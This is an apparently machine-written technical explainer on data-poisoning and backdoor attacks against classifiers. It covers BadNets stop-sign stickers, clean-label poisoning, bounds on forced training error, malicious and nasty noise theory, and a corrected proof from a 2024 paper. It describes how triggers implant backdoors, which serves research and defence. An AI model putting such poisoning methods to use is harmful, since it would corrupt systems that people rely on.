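# When poisoned training data forces every model in a class to make training errors

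## What does it mean to force training error with poisoned data?

In supervised classification, a type of machine learning, a program learns from labeled examples to sort inputs into categories. Each example pairs an input x, such as a photograph, with a label y, such as "stop sign". A model is a rule that gives a label to every possible input, including inputs that were not in the examples. The learner picks its model from a set called the hypothesis class, such as all linear classifiers or all neural networks with a given number of layers and units per layer.

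A model's training error (or empirical error) is the share of training examples it gets wrong. Its population error is the probability that it errs on a fresh example from some distribution, which must always be specified. A learner can compute the training error, but the goal is usually a low population error. The textbook method, empirical risk minimization, picks the model in the class with the lowest training error. Neural network training only approximates this, by adjusting the weights to lower a smooth substitute for the error count.

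The two rates can differ greatly. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. The Inception image network still learned to match all of these random labels, but it got only 9.78% of test images right, about what guessing would achieve. So the training error was zero and the population error was about 90%.

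Data poisoning is an attack on the training set. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a backdoor attack as poisoning that makes the model misclassify inputs containing a particular pattern, called the trigger. The attacker adds a trigger P(x) to some inputs before training, then adds it after training to any input they want the model to misclassify.

In the best-known example, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a detector to tell stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs apart. They added a picture of a sticker, about the size of a Post-it note, to copies of stop-sign photographs and labelled those copies as speed-limit signs. They tried three stickers (a yellow square, a bomb and a flower), and the resulting detectors classified between 90% and 94% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. On ordinary photographs, the detectors' average accuracy was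 between 87% and 90%, compared with 90% for a detector with no backdoor. The researchers then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

### Dirty labels and clean labels

The stop-sign attack is a dirty-label attack. The attacker adds the trigger to inputs and relabels them as the target class, which is the class the attacker wants the model to predict. A clean-label attack changes inputs but not their recorded labels. This restriction is realistic when the attacker doesn't control the labelling. In NIST's malware-detection example, an attacker can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform, but anti-virus software labels them.

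*Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the clean-label procedure. The attacker randomly selects a fraction α of the target-class training examples, where α is the poisoning rate, and replaces each selected input x with x + P(x). The labels and all other examples stay the same. If η is the target class share, meaning the probability that a clean example belongs to the target class, then the poisoned share of the whole training set is about αη. A figure like "10% poisoned" is ambiguous because it can mean a tenth of one class or a tenth of the whole training set.

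Keeping the labels unchanged makes a backdoor harder to plant. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) first added the usual corner pattern only to images of the target class. Even at 25% poisoning, the attack success rate passed 50% for just one class. They explain that a model can recognise a correctly labelled bird by its ordinary features, so training does little to make it rely on the pattern. They then distorted the images before adding the pattern, which made the ordinary features less useful for classification.

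As that remedy shows, "clean-label" here means only that the recorded label is unchanged. The label may no longer look right. Turner and colleagues use a stricter standard, label-consistency, which requires that a human who looks at the poisoned image agree with its label. They also show that their images go from slightly perturbed to visibly incorrect as the permitted distortion grows. The procedure of Yu and colleagues does not by itself prevent P(x) from turning a photograph of a bird into a photograph of a frog. The attack would still count as clean-label because the recorded label would still be "bird".

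The usual safeguard against this is to bound the trigger, so that its size in some stated norm cannot exceed a fixed limit. In their main experiments, Yu and colleagues cap the trigger at 16/255 in the L∞ norm, which means no pixel value may change by more than 16 steps on a 255-step scale.

### The quantity in question

Suppose the poisoned training set contains N examples, with inputs x′ᵢ and labels y′ᵢ, and call the hypothesis class H. The forced error is

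$$\min_{h\in H}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[h(x'_i)\neq y'_i\right],$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. In words, it is the lowest training error that any model in the class can reach on the poisoned data. The question is how large an attacker can make this number.

The definition takes the minimum training error over every model in the class. If somebody trains one network on poisoned data and it gets 5% of the examples wrong, the cause may be bad luck or bad optimization, and some other setting of the weights might have got everything right. A forced error of 5% means that every setting of the weights gets at least 5% wrong. Neither longer training nor a better algorithm can get below 5% unless the learner also moves to a different class or removes some of the data.

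Forcing training error is close to the opposite of what a backdoor attacker normally wants. Gu and colleagues give the attacker two goals: the model must stay accurate on the user's clean validation data, or the user will reject it, and it must misbehave when the trigger appears. Neither goal requires training error. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) count a dirty-label attack as successful only if some model in the class makes no mistakes on the clean and poisoned examples together, so an attack that forces any training error has failed. They point out that low training error helps the attacker, because a user has no obvious reason to suspect a model that has low error on both the corrupted training set and clean test data. They measure whether a class has room for such a model by its memorization capacity, which is roughly the number of extra sets of inputs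 the class can label arbitrarily while staying correct on clean data.

Forcing training error also differs from what NIST calls availability poisoning, which degrades a model on all inputs until it is unusable. Availability poisoning aims to raise population error on clean data, and it can succeed without forcing any training error. In the random-label experiment, for example, the network fitted every training example and was still useless afterwards.

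One reason to study forced error is that guarantees about poisoned models tend to start from training error. Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a network's clean population error is at most (4 − 2α)/(1 − α) times its training error on the poisoned set, plus a term that shrinks like 1/√N as the training set size N grows. At α = 10%, the multiplier is about 4.2. The bound is useful when a network can fit the poisoned data. If the trigger makes a good fit impossible for every network in the class, the bound gets weaker for all of them. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their bound depends implicitly on the trigger in this way.

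### A ceiling on forced error

We can derive a simple limit on what the attacker can achieve just by counting. Let f be any model in the class, and let e be its training error on the clean set, so it gets eN of the N examples wrong. Suppose the attacker alters a fraction r of the examples.

On the examples that the attacker left alone, f gives the same answers as before, so it makes at most eN mistakes there. It might get all rN altered examples wrong, which adds at most rN mistakes. So f makes at most (e + r)N mistakes on the poisoned set, an error rate of at most e + r. The forced error is the minimum over the whole class, so it is also at most e + r. This bound is tightest when f is the model with the lowest error on the clean data.

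In a clean-label attack, r is αη, which is often small. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each class, so η = 0.1. If the attacker poisons 10% of one class, that is 500 images, or 1% of the training set, and the attack can add at most one percentage point to the training error. If the best network in a model class misclassifies 0.2% of the clean training set, the model class still contains a network that misclassifies at most 1.2% of the poisoned set. Poisoning 1% of the training set is realistic, since Yu and colleagues perturb that share of the images in their main CIFAR-10 experiment. Even an attacker who poisons the entire target class can add at most ten percentage points.

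Some attackers add new examples instead of altering old ones, as Gu and colleagues did, which changes the arithmetic slightly. If m poisoned examples are added to N clean ones, f makes at most eN + m mistakes on the N + m examples. Its error rate is therefore at most (1 − r)e + r, where r is the poisoned share of the enlarged set.

The argument holds for a trigger of any size, any labels the attacker chooses and any kind of model, so the ceiling is a useful check on more complicated theorems. If a theorem implies that some attack forces an error above e + r, then either the theorem is wrong or no attack can meet its conditions.

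Learning theorists also use this counting in reverse. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, studies "nasty noise", in which an adversary looks at a clean sample and then corrupts a chosen share of it however it likes. Blanc observes that if a rule fitted the clean sample but disagrees with some share of the corrupted one, the adversary must have corrupted at least that share of the points.

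Blanc's setting also shows that the ceiling applies only to training error. Suppose that the true rule belongs to the class, so that e = 0, and that the adversary corrupts a share r of the sample. The learner can find a model that errs on at most r of the corrupted sample. But that model may fit every corrupted point and make all its errors on untouched ones, in which case it errs on up to 2r of the original clean sample. Blanc cites a result of Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz that, in the worst case, no learner that outputs a fixed rule can get its population error below about 2r. An attacker who corrupts 1% of the data can therefore, in the worst case, cause about 2% error on clean inputs while training error is at most 1%.

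Whether an attacker can reach the ceiling depends on the class. Suppose the class contains only one model, which gets every clean example right. If the attacker can change each chosen input so that this model gets it wrong, the forced error is exactly r, because the learner has no other model to pick. At the other extreme, a class that can fit any labelling of distinct inputs has a forced error of zero, unless the attacker produces identical inputs with different labels.

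### Overlap and expressiveness

An appendix proposition by Yu and colleagues is meant to cover the cases between these extremes, using one quantity for the trigger and one for the class. A later section examines it.

The overlap constant τ describes how thoroughly the poisoned inputs mix with the clean inputs of other classes. It is the largest number such that, for every region A of the input space,

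$$\Pr[\text{poisoned input in } A]\ \geq\ \tau\cdot\Pr[\text{clean non-target input in } A].$$

τ is at most 1, because A can be the whole space, and it equals 1 only when the two distributions are the same. It is zero if clean non-target inputs fall in some region with positive probability and poisoned inputs fall there with probability zero.

An ordinary sticker gives τ = 0. Suppose the target class is speed-limit signs, and every poisoned photograph has a yellow square on it but no clean photograph does. Let A be the set of photographs without a yellow square. Clean stop signs and warning signs always fall in A, and poisoned inputs never do. For τ to be positive, the altered speed-limit signs would sometimes have to pass for unaltered stop signs and warning signs, in all their variety. As in the example of the bird that became a frog, this would take a much stranger trigger than attackers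 normally use.

The second quantity, Rademacher complexity, measures how expressive a class is by how well its best model can match random signs. For k examples from a distribution D, the formula is

$$\mathrm{Rad}_k^{D}(H)=\mathbb{E}_{x_1,\dots,x_k\sim D}\ \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\sup_{h\in H}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i\,h(x_i)\right].$$

We draw k examples and toss a fair coin for each to set σᵢ to +1 or −1. The term h(xᵢ) is a model's loss on example i, a number between 0 and 1. In the simplest case, it is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. We multiply each loss by its sign and take the average, then find the model that makes this average as large as possible (the supremum, or "sup"). Finally, we average the result over many coin tosses and many draws of the examples.

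If the class contains one fixed model, the plus and minus signs cancel on average and the complexity is zero. If the class can fit any labelling, then for every pattern of signs it has a model that errs on exactly the examples marked +1. The sum then equals the number of plus signs, which is about half the number of examples, so the complexity is 1/2.

Small classes have a complexity near the lower end. For example, a class might contain two models, one always right and one always wrong. The learner can pick the second when the random signs have a positive sum and the first otherwise, which gives a complexity of about 0.4/√k, or 0.04 with 100 examples and 0.004 with 10,000. With only two models to choose from, the learner can match a few random signs by luck, but hardly any of them once the sample is large.

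The scale depends on the convention, so numbers from different papers need converting before they are compared. Zhang and colleagues apply the formula to models that output +1 or −1, which makes their maximum 1. They expect many neural networks to come close to it because the networks in their experiments fitted random labels so well. Blanc includes a factor of 2 in the definition and takes an absolute value, which changes the maximum again.

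Nobody can compute the quantity exactly for a real deep network, because the supremum is over every possible setting of the weights. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) calls the exact computation infeasible for state-of-the-art models and develops an experimental substitute, also based on fitting random labels.

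## When do conflicting labels make every model err?

A model gives exactly one label to each input, so if a training set contains the same input twice with different labels, every model gets at least one of the two examples wrong, no matter how many layers it has. A clean-label attacker can create conflicts like this without changing any labels, but needs a trigger that moves target-class inputs to where clean inputs of another class lie. The moved inputs keep the target label, while the clean inputs around them have the other class's label.

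Suppose each input is a single number. Non-target inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, target inputs between 2 and 3, and each class makes up half the data, so η = 0.5. Before the attack, the rule "predict the target class above 1.5" is always right. The attacker then poisons a fifth of the target class (α = 0.2) with a trigger that subtracts 2. A target input at 2.37 becomes 0.37, which is in the non-target range, but keeps its target label.

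After poisoning, every 100 examples contain, on average, 50 non-target inputs between 0 and 1, 10 poisoned inputs between 0 and 1, and 40 untouched target inputs between 2 and 3. Everywhere between 0 and 1, a sixth of the inputs have the target label, and a model can't tell from the input which ones they are. On new examples, the best possible model predicts the non-target class for all inputs between 0 and 1 and gets the 10 poisoned ones wrong. So every model has a population error of at least 10% on the poisoned distribution.

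### The overlap floor

The same reasoning gives a lower bound on the error for any data and any trigger. The poisoned distribution is the clean distribution with the trigger added to each target-class example with probability α. Non-target examples then have total probability 1 − η, and poisoned examples have total probability αη.

For any region A of the input space, let q(A) be the probability that a clean non-target input falls in A. A poisoned input falls in A with probability at least τ·q(A), by the definition of the overlap constant τ. So the target label has probability mass at least αητ·q(A) in A, and the other labels together have (1 − η)·q(A).

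Now take any classifier, and let A be the set of inputs for which it predicts something other than the target class. Inside A, it is wrong on every example with the target label, which contributes at least αητ·q(A) to its error. Outside A, it predicts the target class and is wrong on every non-target example, which contributes (1 − η)(1 − q(A)). Therefore

$$\text{population error on poisoned data}\ \geq\ \alpha\eta\tau\, q(A)+(1-\eta)\,(1-q(A)).$$

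The right-hand side is a weighted average of αητ and 1 − η, so it is at least the smaller of the two. If η ≤ 1/2, the smaller one is αητ, because α and τ are at most 1 and η is at most 1 − η. Every classifier then has a population error of at least αητ on the poisoned distribution.

The proof holds for any shape of A, whether half of the number line or a million separate pieces, so a more complex model cannot get below the lower bound on error. Randomizing doesn't help either. If a model predicts the target class with some probability at each input, its expected error there is a weighted average of the errors from the two fixed answers, which can't be lower than the smaller of the two.

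The condition η ≤ 1/2 is stricter than necessary, since the argument only needs αητ ≤ 1 − η, but some condition is needed. Suppose 90% of examples belong to the target class and the attacker poisons all of them, with τ = 1. Then αητ is 90%, but a model that always predicts the target class is wrong only 10% of the time.

In the number-line example, the poisoned inputs have the same distribution as the clean non-target inputs, so τ = 1 and every model's population error on poisoned data is at least αη = 10%. The counting argument that limits training error also shows that the lowest possible population error is at most αη, because a model that is perfect on clean data can err only on the poisoned fraction αη of the poisoned distribution. So when η ≤ 1/2, τ = 1, and the class contains a perfect model for the clean task, the lowest possible population error on poisoned data is exactly αη.

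The attack forces 10% error on the poisoned data, but the attacker gains little from it. The rule "predict the target class above 1.5" still has the lowest achievable error on the poisoned data, and it still makes no errors on clean data. The backdoor also fails against a learner who picks this rule, because subtracting 2 from a non-target input gives a value between −2 and −1, which the rule still assigns to the non-target class.

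### When the overlap is uneven

The constant τ is a worst-case ratio over all regions, so it can badly understate the conflict. If the poisoned inputs miss even a small part of the clean non-target inputs' territory, τ is zero. A better method is to compare the two kinds of input point by point. If they have densities p_poisoned and p_non-target, every classifier has a population error on the poisoned distribution of at least

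$$\int \min\big(\alpha\eta\,p_{\text{poisoned}}(x),\ (1-\eta)\,p_{\text{non-target}}(x)\big)\,dx.$$

As before, at each x the classifier either predicts the target class and errs on the non-target examples there, or predicts something else and errs on the poisoned ones. The integral adds up the smaller of these two errors over all x, and it is at least αητ when η ≤ 1/2.

The table shows how the number-line example, still with η = 0.5 and α = 0.2, changes if the attacker sends the poisoned inputs elsewhere. Some of these triggers stretch or squeeze the target inputs, which is allowed because P(x) can differ between inputs.

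| Poisoned inputs lie evenly between | τ | αητ | Integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 0 and 2 | 0.5 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 0 | 0% | 5% |
| 0 and 0.2 | 0 | 0% | 10% |
| 0 and 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 5% |

In the third row, half of the poisoned inputs fall between 0.5 and 1, where they conflict with clean inputs. The other half fall where there are no clean inputs, so a model can label them correctly without mislabeling any clean ones. τ is zero because no poisoned input falls below 0.5, yet every model errs at least 5% of the time.

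The last two rows show that an attacker can also concentrate the poison too much. Between 0 and 0.2, each label accounts for 10 examples in every 100, so the model is wrong on 10 whichever it predicts. If the attacker squeezes the same 10 poisoned examples between 0 and 0.1, they outnumber the 5 clean examples there. The best model then predicts the target class there and is wrong on only 5. This halves the forced error, but the poison has changed the predictions of the best model, which now misclassifies 5% of clean data. An attacker who wants as much training error as possible should keep the poison outnumbered everywhere, while one who wants to change predictions should make it outnumber the clean examples somewhere.

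The integral is exact in all five rows, but in general it is only a lower bound. It leaves out conflicts between clean target and clean non-target inputs, which a hard task has even before an attack, and conflicts among the non-target classes.

### From population error to training error

The floor so far applies to error on fresh examples, whereas forced error is error on the training set itself. The difference matters because two inputs drawn from a continuous range are almost never identical. A poisoned input might be 0.3700 and its nearest clean neighbour 0.3701. A model that can memorize a separate answer for every training input can therefore reach zero training error, although it still errs on at least 10% of fresh poisoned data. To get a floor on training error, we have to limit how expressive the class is.

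The standard tool is a theorem in the textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension*. For N independent examples and any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class satisfies

$$\text{population error}\ \leq\ \text{training error}+2\,\mathrm{Rad}_N(H)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The bound must cover every model in the class because the learner picks the model after seeing the data. The proof therefore bounds the largest gap between population error and training error in the class. Replacing one example changes this gap by at most 1/N, so the gap is rarely far from its average, which accounts for the square-root term. To bound the average, the proof compares the training set with a second, imaginary sample of the same size. Randomly swapping matching examples between the two samples makes no difference on average, and these swaps act as the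 random signs in the definition of Rademacher complexity. Each sample contributes one copy of the complexity, which gives the factor of 2.

People normally use this theorem to conclude that a model with low training error will do well on fresh data. Yu and colleagues use it this way, applying it to the part of the training set that the attacker left alone. But we can also apply it to the poisoned distribution and rearrange it. Every model has a population error of at least αητ there, so with probability at least 1 − δ,

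$$\text{forced error}\ \geq\ \alpha\eta\tau-2\,\mathrm{Rad}_N(H)-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

Here the Rademacher complexity refers to the models' losses on poisoned data. This inequality follows from standard tools in a short derivation. The appendix proposition of Yu and colleagues is a separate result that starts from the same overlap condition.

The theorem requires independent examples, so the derivation assumes each target-class example is poisoned independently with probability α. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) makes the same assumption for a dirty-label attack, where each example becomes a backdoor example with a fixed probability. Yu and colleagues instead poison an exact fraction of the target class, which makes the examples slightly dependent. The difference is small in a large training set. With 5,000 target-class examples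 and α = 0.2, independent poisoning affects 1,000 examples on average, with a standard deviation of about 28. Poisoning 28 more or fewer examples in a training set of 10,000 can change the forced error by at most 0.28 percentage points.

#### How tight is the bound?

Suppose the class in the number-line example contains only rules of the form "predict the target class above θ", where θ can be any number. These rules can label N points on a line in at most N + 1 ways. Massart's lemma, also in the textbook chapter, then implies that the complexity term in the bound is at most √(2 ln(N + 1)/N).

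With N = 10,000 and δ = 5%, the complexity term is 4.3 percentage points and the last term is 1.2, so the forced error is at least 4.5% with 95% probability. With a million examples, this lower bound rises to about 9.3%. With only 1,000 examples, the complexity term alone exceeds 10 percentage points, so the bound is negative and therefore useless.

The true forced error is much closer to 10% than these figures suggest. The rule with θ = 1.5 misclassifies exactly the poisoned examples. Lowering θ past the highest training inputs below 1 removes one mistake for each poisoned example it passes and adds one for each clean example. Clean examples are five times as common, so the total number of mistakes soon rises. A random-walk calculation shows that the best θ makes, on average, only about a quarter of a mistake fewer than θ = 1.5. With 10,000 training examples, even the best of these rules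 therefore gets about 1,000 wrong, give or take about 30 because the number of poisoned examples varies.

The general bound is very weak at realistic poisoning rates. If an attacker poisons 10% of one class in CIFAR-10, αη is 1%. With 50,000 training images and δ = 5%, the last term subtracts 0.55 percentage points. The complexity term subtracts another 0.36 points even if there are only two models, exactly one of which is right on any given example. The guaranteed forced error is then about 0.1% if τ = 1, which is an extreme assumption for photographs. For a class of networks with a complexity near the maximum of 1/2, the complexity term is close to 100 percentage points, so the bound guarantees no error.

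#### Inputs that repeat exactly

No model, however expressive, can fit identical inputs that have conflicting labels. Suppose that in the number-line example the dataset records only the first two decimals of each input, leaving 100 possible values from 0.00 to 0.99. With 10,000 training examples, each value has about 50 copies with the non-target label and 10 with the target label. Even a lookup table with a separate entry for every value gets the 10 wrong. Every model class therefore has a forced error of about 10%, whatever its Rademacher complexity. Exact repeats like this are plausible in a table with a few coarse columns, but much less plausible in photographs.

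In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) say that a learning algorithm "ignores contradictory examples" if adding both (x, +1) and (x, −1) to its training set never changes its output. With two classes, exact empirical risk minimization has this property, because the pair adds one mistake to every model and so leaves their ranking unchanged. In the two-decimal example, we can pair each poisoned input with a clean copy of the same number and delete both. This leaves 4,000 non-target examples and 4,000 target examples with no conflicts. The learner ends up with a rule that separates these perfectly, so all of the forced error comes from the 2,000 deleted examples.

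### Malicious noise

Learning theorists studied conflicting labels long before anyone wrote about backdoors. In 1985 Leslie Valiant proposed a model of learning with malicious noise, in which each example the learner requests has a fixed probability r of coming from an adversary. The adversary can supply anything, has unlimited computing power, and knows the true rule, the data distribution and the learner's internal state.

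Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, worked out how much of this noise any learner can tolerate. In their version, the learner requests positive and negative examples separately. When the adversary can intervene, it chooses the input but not the label, which the learner's request has already fixed. This adversary closely resembles a clean-label attacker with an unlimited trigger, except that it can corrupt both classes.

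The proof uses the method of induced distributions, in which the adversary makes the data identical whichever of two rules is true. For a learner who wants less than 10% error, the proof uses four possible inputs, u, v, w and z. Rule 1 makes u and v positive, rule 2 makes v and w positive, and each rule makes the other two inputs negative. Under both rules, 90% of clean positive examples are v and 90% of clean negative examples are z. The remaining 10% of positives are u under rule 1 and w under rule 2, and the remaining 10% of negatives are w under rule 1 and u under rule 2. A learner who gets u or w wrong therefore has 10% error on one of the classes.

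Now let the noise rate r be 1/11. If rule 1 is true, the adversary answers requests for a positive example with w and requests for a negative example with u. If rule 2 is true, the adversary does the reverse. Under either rule, every 11 positive examples the learner receives include, on average, 9 copies of v, one of u and one of w, and every 11 negative examples include 9 copies of z, one of u and one of w. Because the data have the same distribution under both rules, the learner can only guess between them, however many examples it collects.

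For a general error target ε, the trick works when the fake copies are as common as the real ones, so r = (1 − r)ε. This gives the limit: no learner can guarantee an error below ε unless

$$r<\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

In Kearns and Li's summary, 90% accuracy requires less than about 10% noise. The limit applies to any class that contains two rules related in this way, even if the learner has unlimited time and data.

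Kearns and Li's limit concerns errors on clean data, and they stress that they do not ask the learner to "fit the noise". But the same construction also forces training errors. If the learner requests equal numbers of positives and negatives, u and w each appear equally often with both labels, so every model is wrong on half of their appearances. In a training set of 22 examples, that is two mistakes, or 1/11 of the set. This fraction equals r, the upper bound from the counting argument.

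Conflicting labels can also force training errors without damaging predictions on clean data. Kearns and Li contrast malicious noise with a milder kind in which labels flip at random. If 10% of labels flip at random, every classifier has an error of at least 10% on the noisy distribution. But the correct label is still the majority everywhere, and Angluin and Laird showed that, for several classes of rules, a learner can tolerate any rate of random flips below one half. The number-line attack also adds training errors without harming clean predictions, because the clean examples still outnumber the poisoned ones at every point.

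Learning also takes a lot of data when the noise rate is close to Kearns and Li's limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* analyses the strategy of choosing the rule with the fewest training errors. When the gap Δ between the noise rate and the limit is small, this strategy needs at least on the order of dε/Δ² examples, so halving the gap quadruples this minimum. Here d is the class's VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

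### Nasty noise

The malicious adversary cannot choose which examples to corrupt. *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999) removes this restriction. Its nasty adversary sees the whole clean sample before choosing which examples to replace, and r is now the average share replaced. The worst-case limit on a fixed rule's clean error is then the 2r mentioned earlier, for any non-trivial class.

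Blanc explains where the factor of 2 comes from. Suppose two rules agree everywhere except on one input, which makes up a share 2r of the data. The adversary flips the label on half of its copies, using the whole budget of r. The input now appears equally often with each label, whichever rule is true. A learner who must choose one label and chooses the wrong one will be wrong on all of the copies, a share 2r of clean data. The forced training error is only r, because either label fits half of the copies.

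A malicious adversary can't do as well because it can't remove the genuine copies and has to match each one with a fake. As a result, the lowest error a fixed rule can guarantee is r/(1 − r) under malicious noise, which is Kearns and Li's limit rearranged, and 2r under nasty noise. At r = 10%, these are about 11% and 20%.

Randomized predictions can reduce error on clean data. In the example with one disputed input, a learner who predicts each label half the time is wrong on a share r of clean data instead of risking 2r. Blanc proved in 2026 that randomized rules can get arbitrarily close to half the old limit for malicious noise. For nasty noise, they can get arbitrarily close to 1.5r, or to r if the learner knows the distribution of the inputs. Randomizing doesn't reduce forced training error, because no mixture of two answers fits conflicting labels better than the better of the two.

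### How an attacker with a trigger differs

An attacker who can only add triggers is much weaker than either of these adversaries. In the procedure of Yu and colleagues, the attacker can alter only a random part of one class, must keep its labels, and usually faces a limit on the size of the trigger P(x). Without that limit, the attacker can change x into any input, and the main remaining differences from malicious noise are that the attacker affects only one class and can't choose new labels.

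The attacker also can't choose the clean data. Kearns and Li prove their limit by choosing a clean distribution that suits the adversary, with all of the probability on four inputs. On real data, the inputs where two plausible rules disagree may be rare, or the trigger may be unable to reach them. The limits ε/(1 + ε) and 2r describe the worst case, so they don't predict the damage from a particular trigger. To predict that, we need the overlap between the poisoned inputs and the clean ones, which the integral measures.

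Whether the labels are correct matters even more. In *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody study an attacker who gets to replace each training example with probability p, as in malicious noise, but must use correctly labeled examples. They prove that if the class contains a perfect rule and the task is learnable in the usual way without the attack, it remains learnable under the attack. The perfect rule still fits every example, including the replacements, so the forced error is zero. The examples the attacker didn't get to replace are enough to rule out any model with high error on clean data.

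A clean-label attack need not satisfy this condition. In the number-line example, the poisoned input 0.37 has the label "target", but the rule that fits the clean data classifies it as non-target, so the trigger has made the old label wrong. If some rule in the class fits the clean data and gives every poisoned input its assigned label, that rule makes no training errors, so the attack can't force any. Turner and colleagues favour stricter, label-consistent attacks, in which a human would agree with the label on every poisoned image. These attacks can't force training errors as long as the class contains a rule that fits the clean data and agrees with the human about the poisoned images.

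An attack can still do harm when every label is correct. Mahloujifar and colleagues also consider an attacker who can choose which examples to replace, up to a fixed share of the training set, and show that this attacker can make learning impossible in some cases, even with correct labels. For instance, the attacker could replace every example from a rare region with a duplicate from elsewhere. The learner would then have no evidence about the rare region and could get all of it wrong while making no training errors.

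## What did the 2024 theorem prove, and does its proof hold?

Yu and colleagues used a different argument to reach a conclusion similar to the overlap floor. Their result, Proposition B.2 in the appendix "Poison Impact Empirical Errors", is meant to support a remark in their main text that an unsuitable trigger can cause a large training error. The idea behind the proof is good, but the last step contains an algebra mistake, and the printed bound is false at ordinary poisoning rates. The mistake is easy to correct, though the corrected bound is guaranteed to hold only with a probability so low that it has almost no practical use.

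### The statement

The proposition has four assumptions:

- For any model and any input, the losses for two different labels add up to at least 1.
- The target class makes up at most half of the data, so η ≤ 0.5.
- The poisoned inputs cover the clean non-target inputs with an overlap constant τ above zero.
- The Rademacher complexity of the class, measured on N clean non-target examples, is at most V.

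The first assumption means that no model can satisfy two labels at once. It holds if the loss counts mistakes, or if it is one minus the probability that the model gives to the label. With the second loss, a network that gives 60% to "stop sign" and 30% to "speed-limit sign" has losses of 0.4 and 0.7, which add to 1.1.

Now define

$$Q=\eta^{N}\tau^{N\alpha}.$$

Choose δ small enough that α − δ/Q and 0.5 − 2δα/Q − Vα are both positive. Then, according to Yu and colleagues, with probability δ every model in the class has an average loss on the poisoned training set greater than

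$$\frac{0.5-2\delta\alpha/Q-V\alpha}{\alpha-\delta/Q}.$$

If the loss counts mistakes, this is a lower bound on the forced error. The bound looks suspicious because α is in the denominator, so an attacker who poisons less of the data would apparently force more error.

### How the proof works

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that for almost every poisoned training set, some model in the class fits well. Yu and colleagues show that the class must then match random signs well on clean non-target inputs, which makes its complexity larger than V.

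The road-sign example, with speed-limit signs as the target class, shows why. Suppose we take four clean photographs of stop signs and toss a coin to assign each one a + or −, getting +, −, +, −. To match this pattern, a model needs a high loss on the first and third photographs and a low loss on the second and fourth.

A poisoned training set could happen to contain the same four images. The second and fourth are clean stop signs with the right label. The first and third are speed-limit signs that the trigger has made identical to our stop signs, and they are still labeled "speed-limit sign". A model that fits this training set calls the first and third images speed-limit signs and the other two stop signs. But our four original photographs all show stop signs, so the model is wrong on exactly the ones marked +, and its errors match the coin tosses.

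Under the overlap condition, poisoned inputs can fall anywhere that clean non-target inputs do. Any subset of the four photographs could therefore be the poisoned ones, so training sets like this are possible for every pattern of signs.

Lemma B.4 makes the argument quantitative. Assume that, with probability at least 1 − δ, some model in the class has a training error of at most ε on the poisoned set. Take K clean non-target inputs, where K is at most αN. If a perfectly fitted model existed for every pattern of signs, the complexity would be 1/2, the highest possible value. Yu and colleagues subtract two amounts from this:

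$$\mathrm{Rad}_K(H)\ \geq\ \frac12-\frac{N\varepsilon}{K}-\Big(2-\frac{N\varepsilon}{K}\Big)\frac{\delta\alpha}{\eta^{N}\tau^{K}}.$$

The term Nε/K accounts for training errors, because the model may make up to εN mistakes and in the worst case all of them fall among the K inputs. The last term accounts for sets of inputs and signs for which no well-fitted training set exists, which happens at most a fraction δα/(η^N τ^K) of the time.

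The proposition assumes a limit on the complexity for N examples, so one more step is needed. A class that can match signs on K examples can match them at least K/N as well on N examples, because the extra signs cancel on average. Therefore

$$\mathrm{Rad}_N(H)\ \geq\ \frac{K}{N}\,\mathrm{Rad}_K(H).$$

The lemma holds apart from a small counting error. Yu and colleagues say that, for any required number of poisoned examples, at least 1/α different numbers of target-class examples produce it. If K = αN and every sign is +, only one number works, because every example has to belong to the target class. This affects one of the 2^K sign patterns. With N = 100 and α = 0.1, correcting the error increases the lemma's last term by less than 1%.

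### The mistake in the last step

Yu and colleagues finish by setting K = αN, so N/K is 1/α and K/N is α, but they swap these in two places. They multiply the lemma's right-hand side by 1/α instead of α, and they turn the first Nε/K into αε instead of ε/α. They convert the other Nε/K correctly.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples and α = 0.1, so K = 100. A model with training error ε = 1% makes 10 mistakes. If all 10 are among the 100 inputs, the model is wrong on 10% of them, which is ε/α. The printed substitution gives 0.1% instead.

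With the right values, the lemma gives

$$\mathrm{Rad}_N(H)\ \geq\ \alpha\left(\frac12-\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}-\Big(2-\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\Big)\frac{\delta\alpha}{Q}\right)=\frac{\alpha}{2}-\frac{2\delta\alpha^2}{Q}-\varepsilon\Big(1-\frac{\alpha\delta}{Q}\Big).$$

The complexity is at most V, so ε can't be smaller than

$$\frac{\alpha/2-2\delta\alpha^2/Q-V}{1-\alpha\delta/Q}.$$

This is the corrected lower bound on forced error. When δ is much smaller than Q, the corrected bound is about α/2 − V, whereas the printed bound is about 0.5/α − V. The table compares the two bounds for a fairly simple class with V = 0.02.

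| Poisoning rate α | Printed bound | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 498% | 3% |
| 20% | 248% | 8% |
| 50% | 98% | 23% |
| 100% | 48% | 48% |

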